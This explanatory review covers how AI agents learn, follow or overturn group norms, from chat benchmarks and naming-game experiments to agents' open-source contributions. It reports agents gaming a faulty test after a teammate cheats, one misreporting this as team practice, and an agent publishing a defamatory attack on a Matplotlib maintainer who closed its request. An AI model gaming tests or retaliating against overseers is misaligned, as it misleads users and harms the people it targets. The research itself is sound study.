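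Models made repairs after 80.4% of direct callouts and 61.4% of mocking imitations. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often don't recognise irony as criticism. But a callout also names the mistake and may include what to do instead, whereas the newcomer has to work that out from mockery. A newcomer that laughs along may also have understood the criticism without doing anything the judge counts as a repair.

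The correlations are weaker evidence. Jacniacki and Bilski calculated them only from chats with at least one breach, so they leave out any newcomer that learned the norm from the members and never broke it. A negative correlation can also appear without any learning. Suppose a model never learns, and breaks hard norms in 90% of its actions and easy ones in 10%. If it acts eight times, with one demonstration before each action, its first breach comes after an average of 1.1 demonstrations for a hard norm and about four for an easy one, if it breaks the easy norm at all. More demonstrations before the first breach then go with fewer breaches afterward, but only because some norms are easier. The tester could avoid this by choosing at random how many demonstrations to show before the newcomer can act.

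The scripted members broke their own norm in only 2.1% of chats, but according to the judge, they used the assigned type of sanction in only 71.6% of chats with a breach. This makes the comparison between callouts and mockery less clear. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether Jacniacki and Bilski excluded chats that went wrong. They also report 21,952 valid combinations of setting, norm and other features, but their lists allow only 13 × 14 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 15,288.

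### LoSoNA: one reply to a finished transcript

Nobody reacts to the model in LoSoNA. The model reads a chat of 20 to 34 messages, in which members follow the norm two or three times, and replies to the last message. The prompt describes the model as a member of the group, but this transcript is its only information about the group, so it is effectively a newcomer.

In one workplace chat, members answer simple questions by saying where to look. When someone asks how to bypass a cache, a colleague names the file that explains it. When someone asks what time a software release is, another points to the release calendar. In the last message, someone asks which category to use for the education stipend. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by replying that the HR wiki covered it. Qwen2.5 72B failed because it named a category, although people in most offices would have preferred that answer.

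Winiarek and colleagues tested eight models with four prompts. They took three replies per scenario and counted the scenario as a pass if at least two followed the norm. With a plain prompt, the models passed an average of 33.2% of scenarios. Telling the models to answer only the latest message (32.6%) or to consider the group's tone and habits (32.2%) made no real difference, but telling them that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm raised the average to 46.1%.

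| Model | Plain prompt | Told of a possible pattern | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% | +47.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% | +34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% | +10.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% | −10.5 |

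Most of the improvement came from Gemini and Fable. The other six models rose only from 30.3% to 33.8% on average. With only 38 scenarios, each counts for 2.6 points. Mistral's fall is a difference of four scenarios, which could be chance. Gemini's gain is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of 31.6 to 63.2 points.

The hint also made some models fail scenarios they had passed before, but the published counts of these failures don't match the scores. Winiarek and colleagues list two scenarios that Qwen passed only with the hint and seven that it passed only without it. That would lower its score by 13 points, but they report the same score with both prompts.

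Winiarek and colleagues removed scenarios that an earlier Gemini model passed by default, which probably lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the plain prompt and left it more room to improve. This doesn't explain why Fable, an Anthropic model, improved by 34 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the replies, including its own. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 85. They thought 38 replies followed the norm, but the judge had rejected 12 of those, so the true scores may be somewhat higher than the published ones. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave much the same pattern, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Gemini's gain. In SCENE, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the members and judged the results, with no comparable check by people. Another Gemini model may interpret these chats more easily than chats among people.

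### The assistant's manners

SCENE includes pairs of opposite norms, which show what models do by default. These are the average compliance rates across the six models for three of the pairs:

| Norm | Compliance | Opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use first names | 99.3% | Use titles | 64.3% |
| Write a reply | 97.1% | React with an emoji only | 82.6% |
| Give a full answer | 91.3% | Give a short answer | 81.7% |

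All six models did worse when the group used titles, by 27 to 44 points. They defaulted to a casual style and often kept it in formal groups. The 64.3% figure may also overstate how well they adapted. If compliance means avoiding a breach, a message that addresses nobody by name complies with both norms, so a model could score well in a formal group without ever using a title.

Companies train language models to behave like helpful assistants, and this training may explain some of the failures. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to show each of 240 character traits and compared the activity inside the network with its activity when the model behaved normally. For Llama 3.3 70B, which is also in both chat benchmarks, the traits closest to normal behavior included supportive, patient and diplomatic, and those furthest from it included flippant, sarcastic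 and irreverent.

Several of LoSoNA's norms require exactly those distant traits. One group greets bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm, and another responds to updates with cynical complaints. A third responds to a bad exam result by asking what went wrong, without offering sympathy. Qwen failed that norm because it began its reply with "That's rough".

Lu and colleagues found that changing models' internal activity along one direction could make them take on other characters more readily, but they didn't test whether the distance from a model's normal character predicts which norms it breaks. Running LoSoNA with the same change to models' internal activity would directly test this explanation. The explanation can't cover every failure, though, because calling a colleague "Dr" fits the character of a polite assistant.

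### Unable to adapt, or not inclined to

An agent may fail to follow a group's habits because it can't work them out, or because it doesn't treat them as a reason to change its behaviour. Developers may be able to fix the second problem, but not the first, by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Gemini and Fable improved when given only a hint, which suggests that both could already work out most of the norms. Winiarek and colleagues also told models to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the replies. Prompts like this could bring scores close to 100%, so models rarely have trouble following the norms once they know what to do.

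These two models may not have been inclined to adapt without the hint, or they may have been unable to notice the pattern until the hint told them there might be something to find. Someone who has never noticed that their colleagues use titles isn't refusing to use them. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give a second copy of the model the same transcript and ask how the group usually responds. If the second copy can describe a norm that the first ignored, ability isn't the problem, though it might be if neither mentions the norm. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the question itself is a hint.

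For the other six models, inability is more plausible, although a stronger hint might have helped them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test of cultural and social awareness, in which models did much worse when acting as agents on websites than outside web-browsing tasks. So a model may know a norm but not apply it while carrying out a task.

Members' reactions may have the same effect as the hint. With LoSoNA's plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 had the same score. In SCENE, where the prompt contains no hint but members object to breaches, Gemini's repair rate was 22 points higher than Mistral's. Perhaps objections lead Gemini to look more closely at how the group behaves. The benchmarks use different scenarios and measures, so this is only a guess.

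In Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the two explanations have different mathematical shapes. More ability should never make an agent worse at a task, but an inclination can be too weak or too strong. The researchers therefore model the chance of success as:

*A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the inclination, *l* and *u* are the limits of the range that suits the task, and *a* sets how sharply success falls outside that range. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *A* scales the curve so that its highest point is 1. With limits of −1 and 1 and *a* = 2.7, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, 57% at θ = 1 and 7% at θ = 2. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give compliance with norms as an example of such an inclination, but they tested the model on others, such as risk aversion. A newcomer who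 complies too little keeps using first names among people who use titles, and one who complies too much joins in when the group bullies somebody.

### When following the group is wrong

Both benchmarks treat every norm as one the newcomer should follow, but some of the norms are questionable. In LoSoNA, one group never apologises for obvious mistakes, and another states its assessments without hedging. A model that honestly admits uncertainty fails in the second group. One of SCENE's norms is that people who are attacked should respond for themselves, so a newcomer that defends the victim presumably breaks it. LoSoNA and SCENE both warn that models with better social skills may copy harmful behaviour, but neither benchmark's main score would reveal this.

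Language models conform to groups in many other experiments. An early study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), reported that every model it compared tended to conform. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) assigned each of six models a preference for displaying an apple or a banana, told it that others preferred the other fruit, and had it vote. Four models conformed more when the ballot was named instead of secret, and five when the vote would count in a later evaluation. Neither condition provided evidence about the fruit, so the models weren't simply treating the others' preferences as information. Anagnou and Salge suggest that models learned this conformity from human writing, and that a better test would let the group reward or punish disagreement.

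Models conform too much in these conformity experiments and too little in group chats, perhaps because in the experiments the model sees the others' opinion just before it answers, whereas in the chats it has to infer a habit from a long conversation. The habit may also be far from the model's own style. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily moved towards answers close to their own but hardly at all towards distant ones.

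Conformity can extend to moral judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that six models were more accepting of harming one person to benefit others after discussing the case in a group than when they judged it alone.

It can also extend to cheating. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of AI agents programming tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the instructions, so honest code was bound to fail it. A scripted teammate admitted to cheating and added that everyone did it, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing. These are the shares of agents that cheated:

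| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek's agents followed the teammate in both directions. One told its user that it was "following the team's established practice", although it had heard from only one teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't measure conformity, because its agents submitted their work without reading the message. More than 90% of the Claude agents read the cheating teammate's message. None of them cheated, and most told the user what the teammate had done.

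In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), agents had only one teammate's word to go on. They could see a shared record of their teammates' work on similar tasks. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Far fewer agents copied the same cheat when the record marked it as rejected, so the group's approval mattered. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Some may have copied a cheat because it gave them working code, regardless of the team's opinion. Here too, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

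Objections from honest members reduced cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A newcomer that refuses openly can therefore discourage later members from cheating if it speaks up early.

### Scoring a justified refusal

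A fair test would include both harmless and harmful conventions, and would credit the newcomer for following the first kind and refusing the second. One possible score is:

selectivity = share of harmless conventions followed + share of harmful conventions refused − 1

A newcomer scores 0 if it always follows the group, never follows it, or decides by coin toss, and 1 if it makes the right choice every time. The tester should also report the two shares separately, because a newcomer that follows everything harmless and refuses 40% of what is harmful scores 0.4, the same as one that refuses everything harmful and follows 40% of what is harmless.

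The tester has to decide beforehand which conventions are harmful. Cheating a user or lying to customers clearly is, but rough teasing among friends is harder to judge, since its target may enjoy it and a newcomer can't know the history. In unclear cases, the tester could accept silence or a question as a good response and penalize the newcomer only for joining in.

A newcomer that never noticed a harmful convention would look as if it had refused to follow it. Testing a harmless convention and a harmful one in the same group would help evaluators tell these cases apart. Suppose members of a sales team write very short messages and also hide a product's faults from customers. A newcomer that adopts the short messages but tells customers about the faults has evidently noticed the group's habits and rejected one of them. Reporting the harmful habit, as Claude did with the cheating teammate,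 is even clearer evidence that the newcomer noticed and rejected it.

Instructions to resist the group may not produce this kind of judgement. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often 23 models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a correction when their peers were right. On a general-knowledge exam, the strongest published prompt against conformity raised the rate of keeping correct answers by 7.9 points but lowered the rate of accepting corrections by 15.3. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both, and only in subjects such as mathematics, where models could often work out the answer themselves. If the same trade-off applies to conventions, telling a model to distrust its group would also make it worse at following harmless habits. The model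 would need its own standard for judging each habit, such as what the user asked for or who might get hurt.

The finding that models move most readily towards answers close to their own suggests another test. Members could turn friendly teasing into bullying over several turns, each only slightly harsher than the last. A model that would refuse to join in if it entered the chat once the bullying was under way might go along with every step. The tester could record how far the model went before it stopped.

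## Naming games: when newcomers overturn a convention

In the greeting game, a lone newcomer who waves gives the ten members no reason to stop bowing. But if ten newcomers all wave, each member meets more wavers than bowers and does better by waving too. Newcomers can therefore replace a convention instead of learning it, and in experiments they have often done so with much less than half of the group.

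Most of these experiments use the naming game, in which players have to agree on a name for something without discussing it:

1. The experimenters pair up players at random.
2. Both players in a pair choose a name at the same time.
3. Both gain if the names match and lose a smaller amount if they don't.
4. Each sees what the other chose and can use this in later rounds.
5. The players get new partners and repeat.

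A name spreads because common names match more often, even though nobody rewards the group as a whole for agreeing. Suppose 6 of 24 players say "Anna" and 2 say "Ruth". A player who says Anna matches 5 of the 23 possible partners, and one who says Ruth matches only 1. The players who say Ruth fail more often and keep hearing Anna, so they tend to switch, which makes Anna match even more often.

### Groups of people

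In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and asked pairs of them to name a pictured face, paying each player 50 cents if the names matched and deducting 25 cents if they didn't. In every group where any two players could be paired, more than 60% of players used the same name by round 12, and all of them did by about round 22. A group of 96 took about as long to agree as groups of 24. When players could meet only the same four neighbours, no group agreed on a single name, and on average about a third of players used the most popular one. A newcomer to one of those groups would have had to learn the name its own neighbours used.

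Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then tested how many people it takes to replace an established name. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates began entering a different one and never changed it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, 72% to 100% of the other players were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, but ten groups are too few to locate the threshold precisely, and the researchers don't expect it to be the same everywhere.

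A minority can win because players judge from a small sample. In Centola and colleagues' model, each player uses whichever name they have met more often in their last 12 observations, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of real choices. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player meets it three times in 12 on average. But about 3% of players will happen to meet it often enough to switch, and they then expose others to it. The share of the group using the new name settles where:

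share = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*(share)

*c* is the share of committed players, and *F* is the chance that the new name makes up more than half of a player's last 12 observations, counting a tie as half a chance. When *c* is 20%, the share of players using the new name stops at about 21%. When *c* is 25%, that share rises to 27.6%, then 29%, and continues until everyone has switched. The equation gives a tipping point of 24.2%, the same as in the researchers' simulations. A chance run of the new name is less likely to sway players who remember more, so the tipping point rises to about 40% when players remember 100 observations.

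### Groups of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced the people with language models. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. The names were ten letters, listed in a new random order every time. Agents saw their last five rounds and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Populations of all four models settled on a shared letter, and all except Llama 2's did so by round 15. A population of 200 took about as long as one of 24.

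The prompt described a 100-round game with a single partner, "Player 2", so the agents had no reason to think they were in a group. Their agreement shows that they followed their recent partners, but not that they recognised a group convention.

The populations also favoured some letters over others. When Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M with no memory of earlier rounds, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 populations settled on M. The bias came from how the model reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common by the third round, which made agents playing it more likely to match their partners and helped it spread further.

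Llama 3 populations also chose M every time, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36 of 40 runs. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Its populations split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

A tester therefore can't predict a group's convention from one agent's default behaviour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size matters too. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. Anagnou and Salge argue that a regularity like this isn't a norm, because repeated runs never produce the alternative.

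Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias as evidence against this. A model trained on descriptions of the game might have learned that groups usually agree, but that wouldn't explain why they agree on M in particular.

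Copies of a model may still agree faster than strangers would. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that ten of 12 small models usually formed conventions when every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent's list was shuffled separately, seven of the eight models retested still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They were still at least twice as fast as a standard simulation, and Bin Tareaf attributes this speed to preferences that all copies share.

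### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues next started populations in full agreement on Q or M and had some agents always use the other letter. These are the smallest numbers of committed agents that replaced the convention:

| Model | Population | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
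| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for them. Replacing M among Llama 2 agents took committed agents making up two-thirds of the population, so a minority was not enough. Llama 3's low figures are hard to compare with the rest because its agents remembered only three rounds and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten.

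If agents followed the majority of their last five partners, the calculation used for people would put the tipping point at about 17%, or four agents in 24. Claude's result is close to that. The Llama results differ so much between the two letters that those models can't just be following the majority.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested 11 pairs of words in populations of 10,000 simulated agents, using choice probabilities measured from four models. When any agent could meet any other, the median tipping point ranged from 0.2% for the words that Llama 3.1 populations favoured less to 43.5% for the words that QwQ-32B populations favoured more. For GPT-4o, the median was 10.2% for the less favoured words and 16.6% for the more favoured ones.

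The tipping point also depended on the committed agents' positions in the network. In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. A newcomer that posts announcements to everyone could therefore have much more influence than one that talks to a few colleagues.

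Bin Tareaf's results also varied by model. Nine models formed conventions and took the tipping test. The smallest minority that overturned the convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two others and 40% for three. The remaining two models kept their convention even against a 40% minority. All these models are old or small, so none of the figures would be a safe limit for current agents.

### What to measure when several newcomers arrive

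Suppose a group has 24 places. The established members all say Anna, while *k* newcomers, copies of one model, always say Ruth. At first, each newcomer matches (*k* − 1)/23 of its partners and each member matches (23 − *k*)/23. If the members follow the 12-observation rule, this happens:

| Newcomers | Share of the group | Newcomer's matches at first | Member's matches at first | Name that survives |
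|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% | 96% | Anna |
| 5 | 21% | 17% | 78% | Anna |
| 6 | 25% | 22% | 74% | Ruth |
| 12 | 50% | 48% | 48% | Ruth |

A single newcomer that fails to adapt mostly harms itself, so its own score is a reasonable measure of the failure. With five newcomers, each member loses about a fifth of its matches, so a tester needs to count the members' losses too. With six, the newcomers' score starts at 22%, but they match everyone once the members have switched to their convention. A tester who looked only at the final score would conclude that the newcomers had adapted, although they never changed.

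The tester can avoid this mistake by recording two figures at the end: the share of newcomers using the old name and the share of original members still using it. Both are 100% if the newcomers adopted the old name and 0% if the original members switched to the newcomers' name. If neither group switched, the first is 0% and the second is 100%. If the original members switched, the tester can then remove the newcomers and let the members keep playing to see whether the change lasts.

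The number of newcomers should also vary between tests. Under Melting Pot's definition, both one newcomer and six would be visitors if the members outnumber them, but averaging the two cases would hide the number at which the convention fails. Testing one copy of the agent six times in separate groups wouldn't reveal that number either.

Six newcomers with six different favourite names would threaten the convention much less, because each name would come up in only about 4% of a member's meetings. Six copies of one model are likely to favour the same name, so their influence adds up. A tester who uses a variety of models as newcomers could therefore miss the danger.

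The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose members leave one at a time and a copy that never adapts replaces each one. The first five copies score badly and the group keeps its name. The group switches when the sixth arrives, although that copy behaves exactly as the first five did. An evaluator who assessed each arrival separately would therefore find nothing unusual about the sixth.

### Newcomers that can adapt and members that might resist

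In the tipping experiments, the researchers fixed the committed agents' behaviour in advance, so the results show how much influence stubborn newcomers have, but not how stubborn a model would be by default. Ordinary agents in Ashery and colleagues' populations weren't stubborn. After a mismatch in the first round, Llama 3.1 switched to its partner's letter about 97% of the time, so a few new copies would probably have adopted the group's letter almost at once.

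Models seem less flexible when they describe things in their own words. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people quickly settled on short descriptions based on what a figure resembled, while pairs of AI agents kept giving long geometric ones. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a convention that the pair didn't adopt.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on a similar game with varying shares of AI agents. When agents made up a small share of the group, they adapted to human-like conventions and helped the group agree. With a middling share, neither side fully adapted and agreement became less stable. With a large share, the group agreed again, but on conventions the agents had written. The experiment was about how conventions form, so it can't show how many agents it would take to replace an established one. But it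 suggests that agents can determine a group's conventions even when no one instructs them to stick to their own.

Ashery and colleagues' tipping tests also offered only two names. Passaro and colleagues note that a larger set gives a population indirect routes from one convention to another, which changes how many committed agents are needed to overturn a convention.

The members had no reason to defend the old name, since they earned the same from either one and couldn't punish anyone for using the new one. Centola and colleagues' simulations suggest that a minority can still overturn the convention if members value the old name twice as much as the new one. But such members would switch only after more than two-thirds of their recent observations were of the new name, which raises the tipping point in the equation above to about 43%. In a group of 24, it would take 11 newcomers instead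 of six.

Sanctions could further raise the number of newcomers needed to overturn a convention, or they could make newcomers adopt it before there are enough of them to overturn it. A tester could find out by letting members penalise anyone who uses the wrong name, leaving the newcomers free to change the name they use, and adding copies of the agent until the old convention fails.

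## AI agents in open-source projects and on Moltbook

In the naming games, researchers chose the names, the rewards and often the newcomers' behaviour. AI agents also join communities that nobody built as a test, and open-source software projects are the best documented of these because their discussions are public. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers then merge or close. Most projects have written rules for contributors and unwritten habits, such as how much to change at once.

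### How often maintainers accept agents' changes

Two studies used the same collection of pull requests from 2025, limited to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out requests that were still open, while *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) counted them as not merged.

| Submitted by | Requests merged or closed | Share merged, leaving out open requests | Share merged, counting open requests |
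|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| People | 6,149 | 82.6% | – |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 43.0% |

Excluding requests that were still open, maintainers merged 77% of the agents' requests, not far below the 83% for people. But Codex submitted two-thirds of the agents' requests, and maintainers merged 58% of those from the other four agents combined. The table's row for people may also include work done with AI, because the researchers put every request without an agent label there.

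Agents also get different jobs. Maintainers merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation but only 55% of changes meant to make software faster. Job type doesn't explain the whole gap between agents, because maintainers accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 61% of Copilot's. Some people may check an agent's work before submitting it, so its merge rate may partly depend on them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that compared pull requests from the same people to the same projects. Projects merged the requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same people had written without it.

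### Broken conventions and broken code

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether an agent wrote bad code or good code that didn't suit the project. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected requests, 562 of them still accessible, and assigned each a main reason for rejection. The last column below shows whether each reason points to a local rule or preference, or to an error that would matter in any project.

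| Main reason for rejection | Requests | Local rule or error? |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | Unknown |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | Could be either |
| Failed automatic build or tests | 99 | Could be either |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | Error |
| Feature the project didn't want | 24 | Local |
| No working content, such as a trial request | 13 | Could be either |
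| Didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 | Could be either |
| Description that misunderstood the task | 7 | Could be either |
| Licence or ownership concerns | 4 | Local |
| Wrong branch of the project | 2 | Local |

Only 30 rejections, about 5%, clearly depended on the particular project's preferences, and 34 were clearly errors. The remaining 89% could be either. Automatic checks, for example, often cover code style as well as bugs, so a failed check may mean the program crashes or a line is too long. A duplicate may come from an agent that ignored the custom of looking for existing requests first, or from two contributors who started at the same time.

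Assigning only one reason to each request also hides some breaches of convention. If an agent's code has a bug and ignores the project's style, the reviewer may mention only the bug.

Nakashima and colleagues had the same difficulty with 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. They found no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' rejections or 62.4% of the people's, so newcomers, whether agents or people, often learn only that their change wasn't merged. Devin automatically closes its own requests after a week without activity, so some rejections aren't the project's decision. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections.

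They also report seven reasons that occurred only among agents' requests, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the sample had 545 requests from agents and only 109 from people. Eight of the agents' requests were too large. If people's requests were too large at the same rate, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of the 109 were.

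Studies of rejections with stated reasons disagree about the main cause. According to Nakashima and colleagues, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) traced most of 92 rejections of Claude Code's work to the project's circumstances, such as a preference for another solution, and fewer to flaws in the code. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a larger study that used a language model to classify rejections, and among those with review comments, the main problem was code that didn't work. The two studies used different categories and covered different agents, so neither gives a reliable figure for broken conventions.

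### Changes that pass every test

Looking only at code that works removes many of the plain errors. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real past problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed agents' patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, so distrust of AI can't easily explain their decisions.

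The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have declined about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

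The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The true rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the agent in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

Some of the declined patches had faults that the tests missed, such as breaking other parts of the program. METR recorded these separately from poor code quality, a category that includes both ignoring the project's standards and writing code that is too long. A verbose patch might be unwelcome in any project, so even this study can't isolate breaches of local convention. METR also told the maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which excluded the common convention of submitting tests with a patch.

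Unlike most human contributors, the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. Testers could check this with a known-rule control, in which one copy of an agent gets the project's style rules and some past reviews, and another gets only the problem to fix. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do considerably better.

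### An agent's dispute with Matplotlib

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up some of Matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave an agent working on its own for days. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that the change addressed a problem the project had labelled a "good first issue".

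Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the project required any new code to involve a person who understood the change. He adds that the maintainers had reserved this problem for beginners, to help them join the project. Describing it had taken longer than fixing it would have, and that effort is wasted if an agent does the work.

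Only part of this was clearly written down beforehand. A copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* from November 2025 told people who used AI to make sure they understood and could explain their changes. It had no rule about agents working alone, and it described good first issues as "particularly suited for new contributors" without reserving them for people. By 23 February 2026, the policy also banned posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Jehudi (2026) quotes that wording in an email about whether another project should adopt it, which he thought too strict. The ban may have been added before or after the agent's request. Matplotlib has since added that it will close AI-generated requests for good first issues.

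The maintainer, Shambaugh, sanctioned the agent publicly by closing its request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Fight back".

The agent had clearly identified the rule that led the maintainer to close its request, because it complained that AI agents weren't welcome. Its failure was in how it responded, when it could have objected to the rule in a comment, asked for the reasons, or taken its work to a project that accepted agents. Benchmarks like SCENE measure whether a newcomer repairs a breach or repeats it, and would have no category for punishing the person who enforced the rule.

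MJ Rathbun later apologised but kept submitting changes to other projects. Those projects may have had different rules, so the later submissions aren't necessarily a relapse. The apology is poor evidence that the agent learned from the group. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, had told it to "act more professional" after it reported the criticism, so the agent may have apologised to follow that instruction.

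The operator also published the agent's personality file, which Shambaugh reproduces. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Even if the agent acted alone, the file may have influenced it more than the model's own inclinations did. Researchers could test this by closing the same request many times in a copy of the project, with and without those lines in the file, and counting the attacks.

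The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth merging, so the agent had both broken a convention and offered an unhelpful change. If they had closed the request without comment, a researcher reading the record wouldn't have known which of these the agent had done.

An agent can't assume that one project's rules apply in the next. NumPy's *AI Policy* bans agents from submitting requests autonomously. silx's *Policy on generative AI* does too, and also bans AI from problems tagged as easy, so that people can learn by solving them. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* emphasize the usefulness of a contribution, whether or not AI helped. These rules protect reviewers' time and beginners' chances to learn. An agent that treated them as arbitrary might wrongly conclude that good code makes up for breaking them.

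### Twelve days on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* whether taking part changes how agents write. They collected 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, posted between the site's launch in late January and 8 February 2026.

The researchers turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the posts have similar meanings and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average embedding of a day's posts soon stopped changing much from day to day, but individual posts remained very different. The community therefore had a stable mix of topics, but its members didn't all write about the same thing.

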